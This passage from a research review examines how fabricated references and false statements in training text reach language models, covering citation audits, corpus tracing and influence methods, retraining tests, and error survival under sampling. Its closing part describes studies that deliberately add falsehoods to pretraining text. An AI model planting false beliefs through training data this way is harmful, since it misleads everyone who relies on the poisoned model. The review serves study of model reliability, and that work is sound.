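Sakai and colleagues studied papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on language processing. They stopped checking a paper once they found one hallucinated reference, so their results can't be used to calculate a rate per reference. They also counted a reference as hallucinated if it resembled a real work but had at least two wrong details, which could sometimes be a human mistake. Their program flagged 2,950 papers, and they confirmed hallucinated references in only 295, or 10%. Among papers with a single flagged reference, 5% contained a hallucinated one, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. Damaged text and gaps in the database usually affect isolated references, so several flagged references in the same paper are much stronger evidence of hallucination.

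Xu and colleagues used a program that flagged 2,530 references, which 16 assistants spent about a month checking. More than half, 1,301, were real works, and 490 were websites and other non-academic sources. Of the rest, 136 had wrong details and 603 could not be traced. An average of 0.89% of papers from 2020 to 2024 had at least one such problem, compared with 1.61% in 2025. The increase of 0.72 percentage points, or about 105 of the 14,607 papers from 2025, is the share apparently due to AI. Blaming AI for the whole 1.61% would more than double that share.

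Xu and colleagues also checked 400 references that their program had accepted, and found no mistakes. This only shows that the miss rate is probably below 0.75%. Since 0.75% of 2.2 million references is about 16,000, the program could still have missed far more than the 603 they found.

The largest audit of individual references is in medicine. In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) examined 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central. Their program checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier. It compared each reference's title with the record for that identifier and searched four databases for titles that didn't match. They found 4,046 fabricated references (0.004% of those checked) in 2,810 papers (0.11% of the papers). The share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Reviewers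 confirmed 91% of a sample of the program's findings, but nobody measured how many fabricated references it missed.

It may have missed a great many. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper on average, so the rate was roughly

51.3 / (10,000 × 39) ≈ 0.013%.

Zhao and colleagues estimate a rate of 0.27% for the same archive in August 2025, about 20 times as high. Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which an invented work is less likely to have. Zhao and colleagues' figure includes any drift in the baseline. The true rate is probably between the two, but the published data don't allow a better estimate.

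None of these data go past April 2026, so we can't tell from them whether the rise continued. That November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) included the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

### How to run a sound audit

A better audit would combine the strengths of these studies:

1. Define a fabricated reference before counting. In particular, decide whether a real title with invented authors qualifies, and count ordinary bibliographic errors separately.
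2. Read references from the authors' source files where possible. Compare a sample with the PDF, and report how many papers yielded no references.
3. Search several databases by title, author and identifier. Record "not found" and "search failed" as different results.
4. Run the same program on papers from before November 2022, in the same fields. To remove the effect of age, check papers from 2021 against a copy of the databases from 2021, and papers from 2025 against a copy from 2025.
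5. Have two people independently examine the unmatched references, or a random sample of them, without knowing when the citing papers came out.
6. Plant fabricated references, including some with real titles, and see how many the program catches. This is more efficient than sampling the references it accepts, because at a miss rate of 0.03% a sample of 10,000 would contain only about three.
7. Report rates per reference and per paper. Calculate the margin of error by resampling whole papers, because fabricated references cluster.

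Even a perfect audit of this kind shows only whether the cited works exist, not whether they support the claims they are cited for. In medicine, about one citation in six does not support its claim.

### How invented references get back into the training text

Many authors post a preprint before a journal reviews their paper, so editors and reviewers have a chance to remove fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 9,245 bioRxiv preprints that had at least one unmatched reference. By December 2025, 3,992 of them had been published elsewhere, including 2,241 in the openly licensed part of PubMed Central. After comparing the preprint and published versions of those 2,241 papers, they estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references in the preprints remained after publication.

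The 85.3% figure relies on the same subtraction as before, because nobody had established which of the unmatched references were fabricated. It also excludes papers that journals rejected, some perhaps because of their references. It therefore shows that accepted papers usually keep their fabricated references, but it doesn't measure the share of all submitted fabricated references that journals let through.

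Corrections after publication are rare. Maxim Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. Google Scholar creates entries for works that it finds only in other papers' bibliographies, and Zhao and colleagues found that such entries for nonexistent publications have become much more common since 2024. A program that relies on one of these entries would wrongly treat the nonexistent publication as real.

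The last step is for a later model to learn the fabricated reference. Zhao and colleagues write that developers often train models on the same open-access papers, and that future models will learn today's hallucinations. Some of these papers very likely end up in training text. Xu and colleagues raise the same concern, but neither group tested whether a model has learned a fabricated reference from a published paper. İlter considers it an open question whether even human authors copy the mixed references into later papers.

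A reference that appears once in a huge corpus may well have no noticeable effect on a model. A model is more likely to learn a mistake that many authors copy. Google Scholar lists 220 citations of AugMix under its wrong title, so a model has had many chances to learn that title. To test whether a model learned fabricated references from published papers, researchers could collect some that appeared before its training cutoff and similar ones that appeared afterwards, then ask the model to complete each from its first few words. If it reproduced the earlier ones accurately more often, it would probably have learned them from those papers.

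## Finding out whether a false statement came from the training text

Fabricated references usually have no source in a model's training text, but other false statements may. If the text is public, a researcher can search it for the source, and for some models the search takes only seconds. It is much harder to show that the model would have answered correctly if the passages found had been correct.

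### The steps of a trace

Suppose a model's summary of the 2019–20 Australian bushfires includes the claim that police in New South Wales arrested 183 arsonists. The researcher should first confirm that the claim is false, because some answers marked wrong are right. In this case, police reported charging only 24 people for allegedly lighting fires on purpose, so the claim is false. A researcher who skips this check will blame the corpus for too many errors, because a search for a true statement will usually find passages that support it.

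The next step is to reduce the answer to a single claim, because a passage can state or contradict "police arrested 183 people for arson" but is unlikely to match a whole summary.

The researcher then searches for both the false version and the true one. The corpus may contain only the false version, only the true one, both or neither. Searching for the false version alone wouldn't show whether the corpus contains only that version or contains the true one a thousand times and the false one once.

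Someone also has to read the matches in context. A passage with the words "183 arsonists" may come from a fact-check that rejects the claim, and a page that contains both "183" and "arson" may be about another country.

The last step is to correct or remove the passages, repeat the training and see whether the false answer becomes less common. Tian and Rizoiu made this comparison with false and corrected bushfire posts, but they chose the posts themselves and trained an already finished model on them. Repeating pretraining to test an error takes far more computation, and most tracing studies stop before this step.

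### Tracing errors in packages, colleges and meetings

*HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) examines about 150,000 answers that 14 models from 2023 and 2024 gave to 10,923 prompts. Programs split each answer into small units, such as single facts or the titles of references, and checked each one. A unit counts as a hallucination if it conflicts with established knowledge or isn't supported by text supplied in the prompt. GPT-4's hallucination rate ranged from a few per cent to 86%, depending on the task.

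They then searched pretraining corpora for the origin of some of these errors, which they sorted into three types:

- Type A: the correct fact is in the corpus.
- Type B: an incorrect fact is in the corpus, or the model took a correct one out of context.
- Type C: the corpus contains neither the correct fact nor the incorrect one.

An error can be both type A and type B if the corpus contains both the correct and the false version. Bang and colleagues define hallucination more narrowly, so a type B error doesn't count as one if any part of the corpus supports it.

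In one task, the models wrote Python programs, which load ready-made code by naming the packages that contain it. Most of the packages they named exist. For OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, 149 of 1,767 did not appear in Python's public package index or its official documentation. Ravichander and colleagues searched for the unique names among such packages:

| Model | Corpus searched | Unique invented names found in it |
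|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Dolma | 28 of 73 (38%) |
| Llama-2 7B | C4 | 23 of 53 (43%) |
| Llama-2 13B | C4 | 26 of 58 (45%) |
| Llama-2 70B | C4 | 31 of 61 (51%) |
| Llama-3 8B | C4 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Llama-3 70B | C4 | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenWebText | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| GPT-4 | OpenWebText | 13 of 25 (52%) |

The samples are small, so the true figure for GPT-4 could easily be 33% or 70%. The percentages also count each invented package name once, however often the model produced it. For both reasons, they don't establish that about half of the packages that models invent come from false text.

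Only OLMo's developers had published their model's training corpus. For the other models, Ravichander and colleagues searched public collections of web pages instead, which may lack documents that a model was trained on and include others that it wasn't. OLMo's figure, 38%, is the only one based on a model's own corpus, and it is also the lowest.

A more serious problem is that most of the matching text may be correct. The researchers read the matches for five names per model. Some were the names of files in the programmer's own project, functions inside other packages or programs in other languages. Others belonged to packages that their developers no longer maintain, or that the index lists under a different name. In all these cases the training text is accurate, and the model has used the name in the wrong place.

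Sometimes a name is counted as invented when the model hasn't made a mistake. Programmers install one package as `djangorestframework` but load it as `rest_framework`, so a program that loads `rest_framework` can be correct, yet that name is counted as invented. Another, `your_project_directory`, is a placeholder for the user to replace. Second names of real packages are particularly likely to appear in a corpus, so including them raises the percentages in the table.

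The results for people were quite different. In one task, the models had to say whether any senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The right answer was always no, but the models often named a senator anyway. For six open models, Ravichander and colleagues examined 500 cases in which a model gave a senator the wrong college. At least for the Llama models, the corpus often included a Wikipedia article that gave the right college. They counted an error as type B only if the false college appeared with the senator's name and at least one of ten sampled documents supported the claim, so they would have missed a false statement that appeared only in documents outside the sample. But the question itself supplied the false college, so a model could make these errors without a source in the corpus.

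In another task, the researchers asked models about meetings between historical figures whose lives didn't overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. They took 100 invented meetings from each of three models and searched the corpus for documents that contained both names. They rarely found a match, even though a document could match without describing a meeting, for example by listing great Europeans. The corpus is therefore an unlikely source for most of these inventions. OLMo confirmed 1,256 of 1,500 impossible meetings, while GPT-4 confirmed three. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that developers' work after pretraining may explain such differences.

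Errors in summaries can also arise without a source in the training text, and many do. When the more capable models summarised a news article, 83% of 100 false statements came from misreading the article, and 17% added something from outside it. For OLMo, additions made up 46% of 50 errors. For each added fact they could trace, the researchers read ten related documents and found none that supported it.

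In these results, the share of errors with a possible source depends heavily on the task. The shares can't be averaged into a figure for models in general, because the researchers chose the tasks and defined type B differently for each one.

### Searching trillions of words for an exact match

Researchers can now search the complete training data of some open models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares an OLMo model's answer with all 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, used to train the model.

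Reading that much text for every answer would take too long, so the system uses an index built in advance. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To look up a phrase, the system goes to where the phrase would be in that order, as a person does with a dictionary, and compares it with the entries on either side. It does this from every position in the answer to find the longest runs of words that also occur in the corpus. It then keeps those that are longest and contain the rarest words, about 23 for an answer of 458 tokens, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. In a test on 98 conversations, this took an average of 4.46 seconds.

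For example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair. OLMoTrace found the same words in OLMo's training data and displayed the documents, usually with links to the original web pages, so a reader can judge whether the sources are reliable. If a claim is false, the search can show that the exact sentence was in the corpus, but the user has to search separately for the true version. OLMoTrace may also miss a short error, such as a wrong year, because it keeps only long runs of words that include rare ones. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

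An exact search also misses sources that are worded differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code in which the researchers had renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on pieces of seven tokens, which seldom contain a changed name. On pieces longer than 15 tokens, it scored about 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how high each method ranked the true source. Each changed name broke the match into short fragments that many documents share.

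Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, counted how often the titles of 6,048 academic papers appeared with the first author's name in two open corpora. Small differences in capitalisation and punctuation changed the counts a lot. Papers with four or fewer citations seemed almost absent.

Zhong and colleagues also asked three models whose training data isn't public to say who wrote each of 9,108 papers. Of all the names on either the model's list or the real one, the share that were invented or missing exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones. When the models could choose from several options, they recognised many of the authors they had failed to name, and Zhong and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor recall rather than missing documents. These models' unpublished corpora may well contain papers that the two open corpora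 lack, so a count near zero in an open corpus is weak evidence that a fact was missing from their training data.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) used retraining to test what exact matching misses (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*). They trained a model and collected 50-token passages whose second half it reproduced exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. When they also deleted text that partly overlapped with the passages, the share fell to about 1%.

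Near-copies and shorter fragments explained many of the completions that survived filtering, and others followed predictable patterns, such as counting. If one of these completions had contained a false statement, an exact search of the filtered corpus would have found nothing, and a researcher might have wrongly concluded that the model had made it up.

### Estimating which passages influenced an answer

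Influence methods look for the passages that changed the model's behaviour, whether or not they share any words with the answer. They estimate what would happen if the developers removed a passage *z* and trained the model again, without actually doing so. The basic formula is

influence of *z* on answer *q* ≈ *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*).

Here *g*(*z*) is a list with one number for each weight, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the training penalty on the passage. *g*(*q*) is the same list for the answer. If the two lists are similar, training on the passage also makes the answer more likely. *H* describes how the penalty curves as the weights change together, and *H*⁻¹ corrects for this. A large model has billions of weights, so researchers have to compress the lists and approximate *H*. Even after compression, the index that Chang and colleagues built for 365 million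 passages took up 87 terabytes.

Their results for wrong answers show that an error can come from text in the corpus that isn't false. For each of the 1,592 answers marked wrong, they retrieved the ten passages with the highest estimated influence. Only 7.1% of these passages stated the model's answer, and many of those answers were correct alternatives. Far more passages only mentioned one of the names involved. When asked for the language of *Présent*, the model answered English instead of French. One of the top passages was a web page that repeated a notice about entries being available in English. The notice isn't false, so correcting every false statement in the corpus would not remove it.

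Keyword search is better than influence methods at finding passages that state a fact. Chang and colleagues tested both on about 5,400 true facts. Keyword search returned a passage stating the fact in its first ten results for 84.5% of them, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. A researcher looking for a false sentence should therefore start with keyword search and use influence methods to look for less direct sources.

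Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods on facts that a small model had learned from the full text but not from a filtered version. They knew which sentences the filter had removed, so they could check whether the methods pointed to those sentences. At best, 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. In a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure for one of the better methods was 19%, while 66% of its top sentences mentioned only one half. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Such fragments may really make a name more likely, so they don't prove that the methods failed, but a researcher can't treat the top-ranked passage as the source of a claim.

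In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on encyclopedia articles about invented subjects, so that they would know the true source of each answer. They then asked about these subjects in five ways, four of which disguised or complicated the question. The best existing search method placed the right article among its first ten results in 37.3% of cases on average, and their own method raised this to 52.2%. The collection included decoy articles on the same topics without the crucial fact, which made the test hard but realistic, because a real corpus has many pages on any popular subject.

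### Removing the passages and training again

Researchers can show that a passage made a difference only by changing the training text. Nadkarni and colleagues used keyword search to find documents related to multiple-choice questions that OLMo models had just learned to answer. They replaced these documents with unrelated ones and repeated that part of the training. Accuracy on the questions fell by 13 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model and the test. Replacing documents chosen by a search for similar meaning lowered accuracy less, by 4 to 30 points. Keyword search can therefore find documents that affect a model's answers, although the models still answered many of the questions correctly without them.

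It is hard to remove a fact completely from training text without removing a lot of other text. When Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, they changed 0.5–4.7% of the documents, and the models still learned many of the facts. The models no longer learned the facts when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, but that changed 17–44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed, so the replaced documents mattered, but the experiment didn't show which of them were responsible.

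*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) reports a similar result for facts in Persian. Removing the sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a fact left many correct answers in place, and removing every mention of the subject eliminated more of them. The experiment tested facts that a model can carry over from one language to another. A search of English text may therefore miss the source of an English answer if the model learned it from text in another language.

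Correcting a false statement avoids part of this problem. Changing "183 arsonists" to the right figure leaves the rest of the page unchanged, so the model still learns about the fires. But the researcher must first find every important version of the falsehood. If the model still gives the false answer afterward, missed copies may be the reason.

The other obstacle is the amount of computing required. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports that checking influence estimates by retraining took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors. Sindlinger and colleagues limited the computing they needed by training on at most 5.6 billion tokens, about 1/800 of OLMo's corpus. Repeating the full pretraining of a leading model for each suspected error is impractical, so researchers have to test many errors at once, rerun only part of the training or use smaller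 models.

### How a nonexistent microscope technique got into models

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is one of the best-documented errors that probably passed from training text into models. Snoswell and colleagues trace the phrase to two accidents. First, software misread the columns of two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*. Then, in 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the phrase in English captions and abstracts. This was probably a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

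A Russian chemist noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website for discussing research. According to Retraction Watch, Springer Nature retracted that paper in 2024 for several reasons, including nonstandard phrases, and another publisher corrected the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the phrase as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper containing it was about cellulose made by bacteria, but later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

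To find out whether models had learned the nonsense phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The 17 most likely continuations from a later GPT-3 model all contained it. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

The early steps of the trace are well supported, because the phrase is certainly wrong, is specific enough to search for, and was in print before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. The later steps are weaker. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3's corpus, so the researchers could only infer that the phrase came from Common Crawl, by comparing what they knew about different models' training data. Nobody appears to have removed the phrase from a corpus and retrained a model. Repeating the mistake while continuing a snippet from a paper is also easier than making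 it unprompted, so the test doesn't show how often a model would recommend the technique to someone who asked how to photograph a cell.

The newer papers may be a result of the models' error as well as a source of it. The engineer Alexander Magazinov suggested to Retraction Watch that an AI model had picked up the phrase and put it into text that other authors then plagiarised. If so, each new paper gives later models another copy to learn from. A developer could delete every document that contains the phrase, but Snoswell and colleagues point out that this would also delete the articles that explain the mistake.

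### A worked tally

An invented example shows how far a search alone can take an estimate. Suppose a model with a public corpus gives 200 answers that a test marks wrong. Experts find that 60 of these are due to mistakes in the answer key or by the grader, which leaves 140 real errors. Researchers reduce each to one claim, search the corpus for both versions and read the matches:

| Found in the corpus | Type in *HALOGEN* | Errors | Share of the 140 real errors |
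|---|---|---|---|
| Only the false version | B | 25 | 18% |
| Both versions | A and B | 35 | 25% |
| Only the true version | A | 50 | 36% |
| Neither version | C | 30 | 21% |

A false passage may be the source of between 25 and 60 of the 140 errors, or 18% to 43%. For 25 errors, the search found a false version of the statement and no correct one. For another 35, it found both.

The result depends on first removing the 60 answers that had mistaken verdicts. Many of those answers are true, so the corpus probably supports them. If the researchers had searched for all 200 answers and found support for 50 of those 60, they would have reported a candidate source for 110 of the 200, or 55%.

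The range of 18% to 43% looks like a lower and an upper bound, but it is neither. Suppose the search detects the false version in only three quarters of the cases where the corpus contains it, because the other passages use different words. The 60 detected cases then imply

60 / 0.75 = 80 errors with a false version in the corpus,

which is 57% of the 140. Missed wording can also lower the bottom figure. If the corpus contains a reworded true version for 10 of the 25 errors in the first row, only 15 errors, or 11%, have the false version alone.

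Even a perfect search would not show what caused the errors. Suppose the researchers corrected the false passages and retrained the model, and 15 of the 25 errors in the first row and 10 of the 35 in the second disappeared. If chance differences between training runs played no part, the inherited share would be 25 of 140, or 18%. If none disappeared, the share would be zero, even though the search had found a candidate source for 43% of the errors. The 35 errors with both versions in the corpus are the hardest to predict without retraining, because they depend on why the model gives one version rather than the other.

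## How much of the corpus's error survives training

When a corpus contains both a true and a false version of a statement, which one a model gives depends on how many documents contain each version, whether the documents' mistakes are independent, and how words are chosen from the model's predictions. Finding both versions in a search of the corpus therefore doesn't show which one the model will give. A model can be much more accurate than its corpus, about as accurate, or less accurate.

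### When correct mentions outnumber mistakes

Suppose each mention of a fact has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a model always gives the version that most mentions support. With three independent mentions, the majority is wrong if two or three of them are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

With five, at least three must be wrong:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%.

If all the mentions are copies of one source, more of them don't help. The percentages below are shares of facts that the model gets wrong:

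| Mentions of each fact | Independent errors | Copies of one source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 10% |

The figures for independent errors are somewhat pessimistic because they are calculated as if all the wrong mentions gave the same wrong answer. If three of five documents each give a different wrong year and the other two give the right one, the right year is still the most common.

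A little copying can account for most of the surviving error. If every fact has five mentions, and for a fifth of the facts all five are copied from one source, the model gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.86% ≈ 2.7% of facts wrong. About three quarters of those errors are among the copied facts.

When most mentions are wrong, following the majority increases the error rate. If each of five mentions has a 60% chance of containing the same mistake, the majority is wrong 68% of the time. The same would happen with Stang's commentary on the Newcastle–Ottawa scale, because almost all indirect quotations of it reversed its meaning.

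### Picking the likeliest answer or sampling

Training doesn't literally count votes, but it does push a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its text. A program then uses these probabilities to pick each word, and a setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly it favours the likeliest ones. It usually replaces each probability *p* with

*p*^(1/*T*) / (sum of *p*^(1/*T*) over all the options).

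Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and a single wrong answer 10%. At a temperature of 1, answers are sampled in proportion to these probabilities, so the wrong answer appears 10% of the time. At 0.5 it appears 1.2% of the time, and near zero it almost never appears. The same model can therefore repeat its corpus's errors or filter them out, depending on the sampling temperature, which is not part of training.

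Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model sampled at a temperature of 1 can't do better than its best source. They assume that every source covers every question equally often and that the model fits unlimited text perfectly. The model's probabilities are then the average of the sources' probabilities, so its accuracy is the average of their accuracies. With three sources that are right 60%, 80% and 90% of the time, the model is right about 77% of the time.

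Lowering the temperature far enough removes this limit if always picking the most likely answer would beat the best source. This can happen even with one source. If a writer knows every answer but writes a random one 10% of the time, the right answer is still the most likely, so a model sampled at low temperature avoids the writer's errors.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million weights on the written moves of games by human players rated only up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players up to 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 made the model trained on players up to 1000 choose the same move as a strong chess program 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

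The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random mistakes explain the gap between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not the gap between 1500 and 2000. The stronger players' games did vary less in common positions. Three models are not much evidence for this explanation, but it makes mathematical sense, since picking the most common move can't remove a mistake that most players make.

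In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with facts. They took a network of facts from Wikidata and gave the people and places fictional names so that the model couldn't already know the answers. They then simulated 100 sources, each with the right answer for a random 20% of the facts and a wrong one for the rest. After further training on paragraphs from these sources, GPT-2 got over 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most likely answer, but only about 20% when it sampled answers at a temperature of 1.

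Although 80% of the corpus's statements were wrong, the model trained on it got about 80% of the facts right. This was possible because the wrong answers were scattered. On a typical question, about 20 sources gave the right answer, while the other 80 were split among many wrong ones. Few real mistakes are this independent, so the result shows that a model can filter out this much error, but not that it usually will.

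### When some sources are more reliable than others

A model can also beat its sources if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about cryptography 50% of the time, and a cryptographer is the reverse. Tested equally on both subjects, each scores 70%. If each writes three quarters of the text on their own subject, a model that samples in proportion to the text scores

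0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

The model beats both sources without a lower sampling temperature. This doesn't contradict the proof in *Transcendence*, which assumes that all sources write about each topic equally often.

Abreu and colleagues trained a model on simulated sources that knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough sources, each writing mainly about its own area, the model became almost perfectly accurate. They present this as the remedy when non-experts share a misconception. However, their simulation seems to have drawn each source's wrong answers independently, so it doesn't show how much expert writing it takes to outweigh one popular myth.

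A model may also learn to recognise unreliable text. If a page says the moon landing was a hoax, the next claim on it is more likely to be false, so a model can predict the page better by tracking its reliability. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random. The models first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true statements from false ones. After a true first statement, they became more confident in the correct completion of the second.

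Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled each event to test whether falsehoods cluster in real text. Of the events with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". Two events from the same article were both certain-false 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. But such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place could count as false. The clustering is therefore weak evidence that articles with one factual error tend to contain others.

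If models do learn such a signal, they can store both a myth and its correction, and the prompt can determine which one they give. Ravfogel and colleagues found that false statements at the start of a prompt made later false completions more likely in large pretrained models too. A test made up of neutral questions may therefore miss inherited errors that appear when a user's message contains a related falsehood.

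### Random mistakes and consistent false rules

In the experiments above, the right answer was usually the most common one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studies the case where right and wrong answers are equally common. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 mathematical problems appeared once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version the errors were random, and in another all the errors on a given type of problem followed the same false rule.

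Krestnikov measured the probability that the model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every wrong one that the error generator could have written:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + sum of *P*(false) over all the possible errors).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. A model with 86 million weights scored 59.0% when the errors in its training text were random. A model of the same size scored 48.8% when the errors followed a consistent rule, or 49.3% when the right and wrong solutions also had the same length, so it showed no preference for the correct solutions.

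Earlier studies mostly compared the correct answer with one wrong answer, which exaggerates a model's preference for the correct one. The errors here could take an average of 12 forms. If a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly over 12 wrong ones, each wrong solution gets about 4%. The correct solution is then more likely than any single wrong one, even though the model is wrong half the time. In pairwise comparisons, the 86-million-weight model preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs.

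Users see only the answer the model gives, so the comparison with a single wrong answer still matters to them. When the models solved 500 new problems, always choosing the most likely next character, those trained on random errors got 52.8% right and those trained on the consistent rule got 35.5%. Krestnikov also added more random errors per problem. With four wrong solutions for every correct one, the correct solution still received 36.1% of the probability, compared with 20% for a model that matched the corpus frequencies. That leaves an average of no more than 16% for each of the four wrong solutions.

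Consistent errors had no such disadvantage. When 60% of the solutions in a similar corpus followed the false rule, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, the model preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs.

#### Errors that a model can learn to predict

Wrong answers can be predictable without following one simple rule. In another experiment, Krestnikov kept the same list of possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem, and varied only the method of choosing among them. In one corpus the choice was random. In another it depended on the last digit of a number in the problem, a pattern the model could learn. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, the correct answer's share was 54.5–56.8% with random choices and 43.1–44.7% with the learnable pattern. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was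 close to 50%.

The fall below 50% may reflect lower confidence in the correct answer rather than a shift towards the false pattern. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong one that the pattern selected, a model with 474 million weights still gave the correct answer 65.1% of the probability. The two corpora also contained different problems, so the models may not have been equally good at the arithmetic.

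The finding that models don't filter out consistent errors had one clear exception. When a false rule added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem but left the rest of the solution correct, the 86-million-weight model gave the correct answer 55.6% of the probability. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it is unclear which consistent false rules models filter out.

#### A withdrawn explanation

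In the first version of the study, Krestnikov argued that models favour correct answers because a consistent set of them takes less information to store than many unrelated errors. The main evidence was that the correct answer won 47% of comparisons when there was one false rule and 79% when there were two. But the win rate rose only because the second rule split the errors' probability between two answers. The correct answer's share of the total probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. A second experiment, with false rules that took more or less information to store, failed in much the same way. Krestnikov withdrew the claim that more complicated false systems are filtered out more strongly, and now treats compression as a motivation for the research, not a measured mechanism.

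The size of the models also limits the results. On the main corpus, models with 3.5 to 26 million weights showed no preference for correct solutions, but the measure may be partly at fault. Even when Krestnikov trained the smallest model on a related corpus with no errors, the correct answer's share was only 64.1%, because the model gave a lot of probability to errors it had never seen. The largest models in the study are far smaller than leading ones, and almost all the clear results come from artificial mathematics. These results make it plausible that predictable mistakes survive training better than random ones, but they don't give a survival rate for the errors on web pages.

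### Common misconceptions

Misconceptions are the most natural example of shared error. People who believe that a broken mirror brings bad luck generally agree that it lasts seven years. In 2021, the best model scored 58% on TruthfulQA, the test built around such beliefs, but that score is now mainly of historical interest. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) write in *Judging by the Cover* that current models approach the human baseline on a two-choice version of the test that its creators released in 2025.

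It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is real. The creators introduced the two-choice version because test-taking tricks, such as choosing the odd one out, worked well on the original multiple-choice questions. But the new version has a similar weakness. Namjoo and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on six features of the answers, including their length and the number of negative and hedging words. Without access to the questions, it identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the count of negative words was removed, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

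Negative words are useful clues because the true answer to a question about a myth is often that nothing happens. A model could learn to choose cautious denials without learning which beliefs are false. Namjoo and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a small language model reached 83% after being trained to judge the answers without the questions. The 83% is less clear evidence of a flaw than the 68.9%, because an answer can be recognisably false on its own and the model may have used real knowledge to judge it.

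Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to the problem, leaving 476 of 790. The six features hardly distinguish true answers from false ones in the remaining pairs. This makes the test fairer, but it still can't show whether a model that avoids a myth learned the truth from its corpus or from later fine-tuning.

Models saved during pretraining provide better evidence about the corpus itself. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of the open models OLMo3 and Apertus. The researchers showed each version obviously true and obviously false statements with the correct labels, then asked it to label common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there.

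During training, the models switched abruptly between labelling statements by what was true and by what merely sounded true, even while their scores on ordinary tests were stable. The switching continued after trillions of tokens. A base model may therefore repeat a misconception partly because of when its developers stopped training. Researchers who compare a finished model trained on the original corpus with one trained on a corrected corpus could mistake such a switch for an inherited error, so they should compare several saved versions of each model.

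### Adding falsehoods to the training text

Researchers can measure more directly how much error a model inherits by adding known falsehoods to its training text. In the studies below, they report the amount added as a share of the statements about a fact, as a number of documents, or as a share of the whole corpus.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on text about 52 well-established facts. Each fact had one false alternative, such as the tiger as the fastest animal instead of the cheetah. The false versions appeared in posts, news items, encyclopedia entries and other styles:

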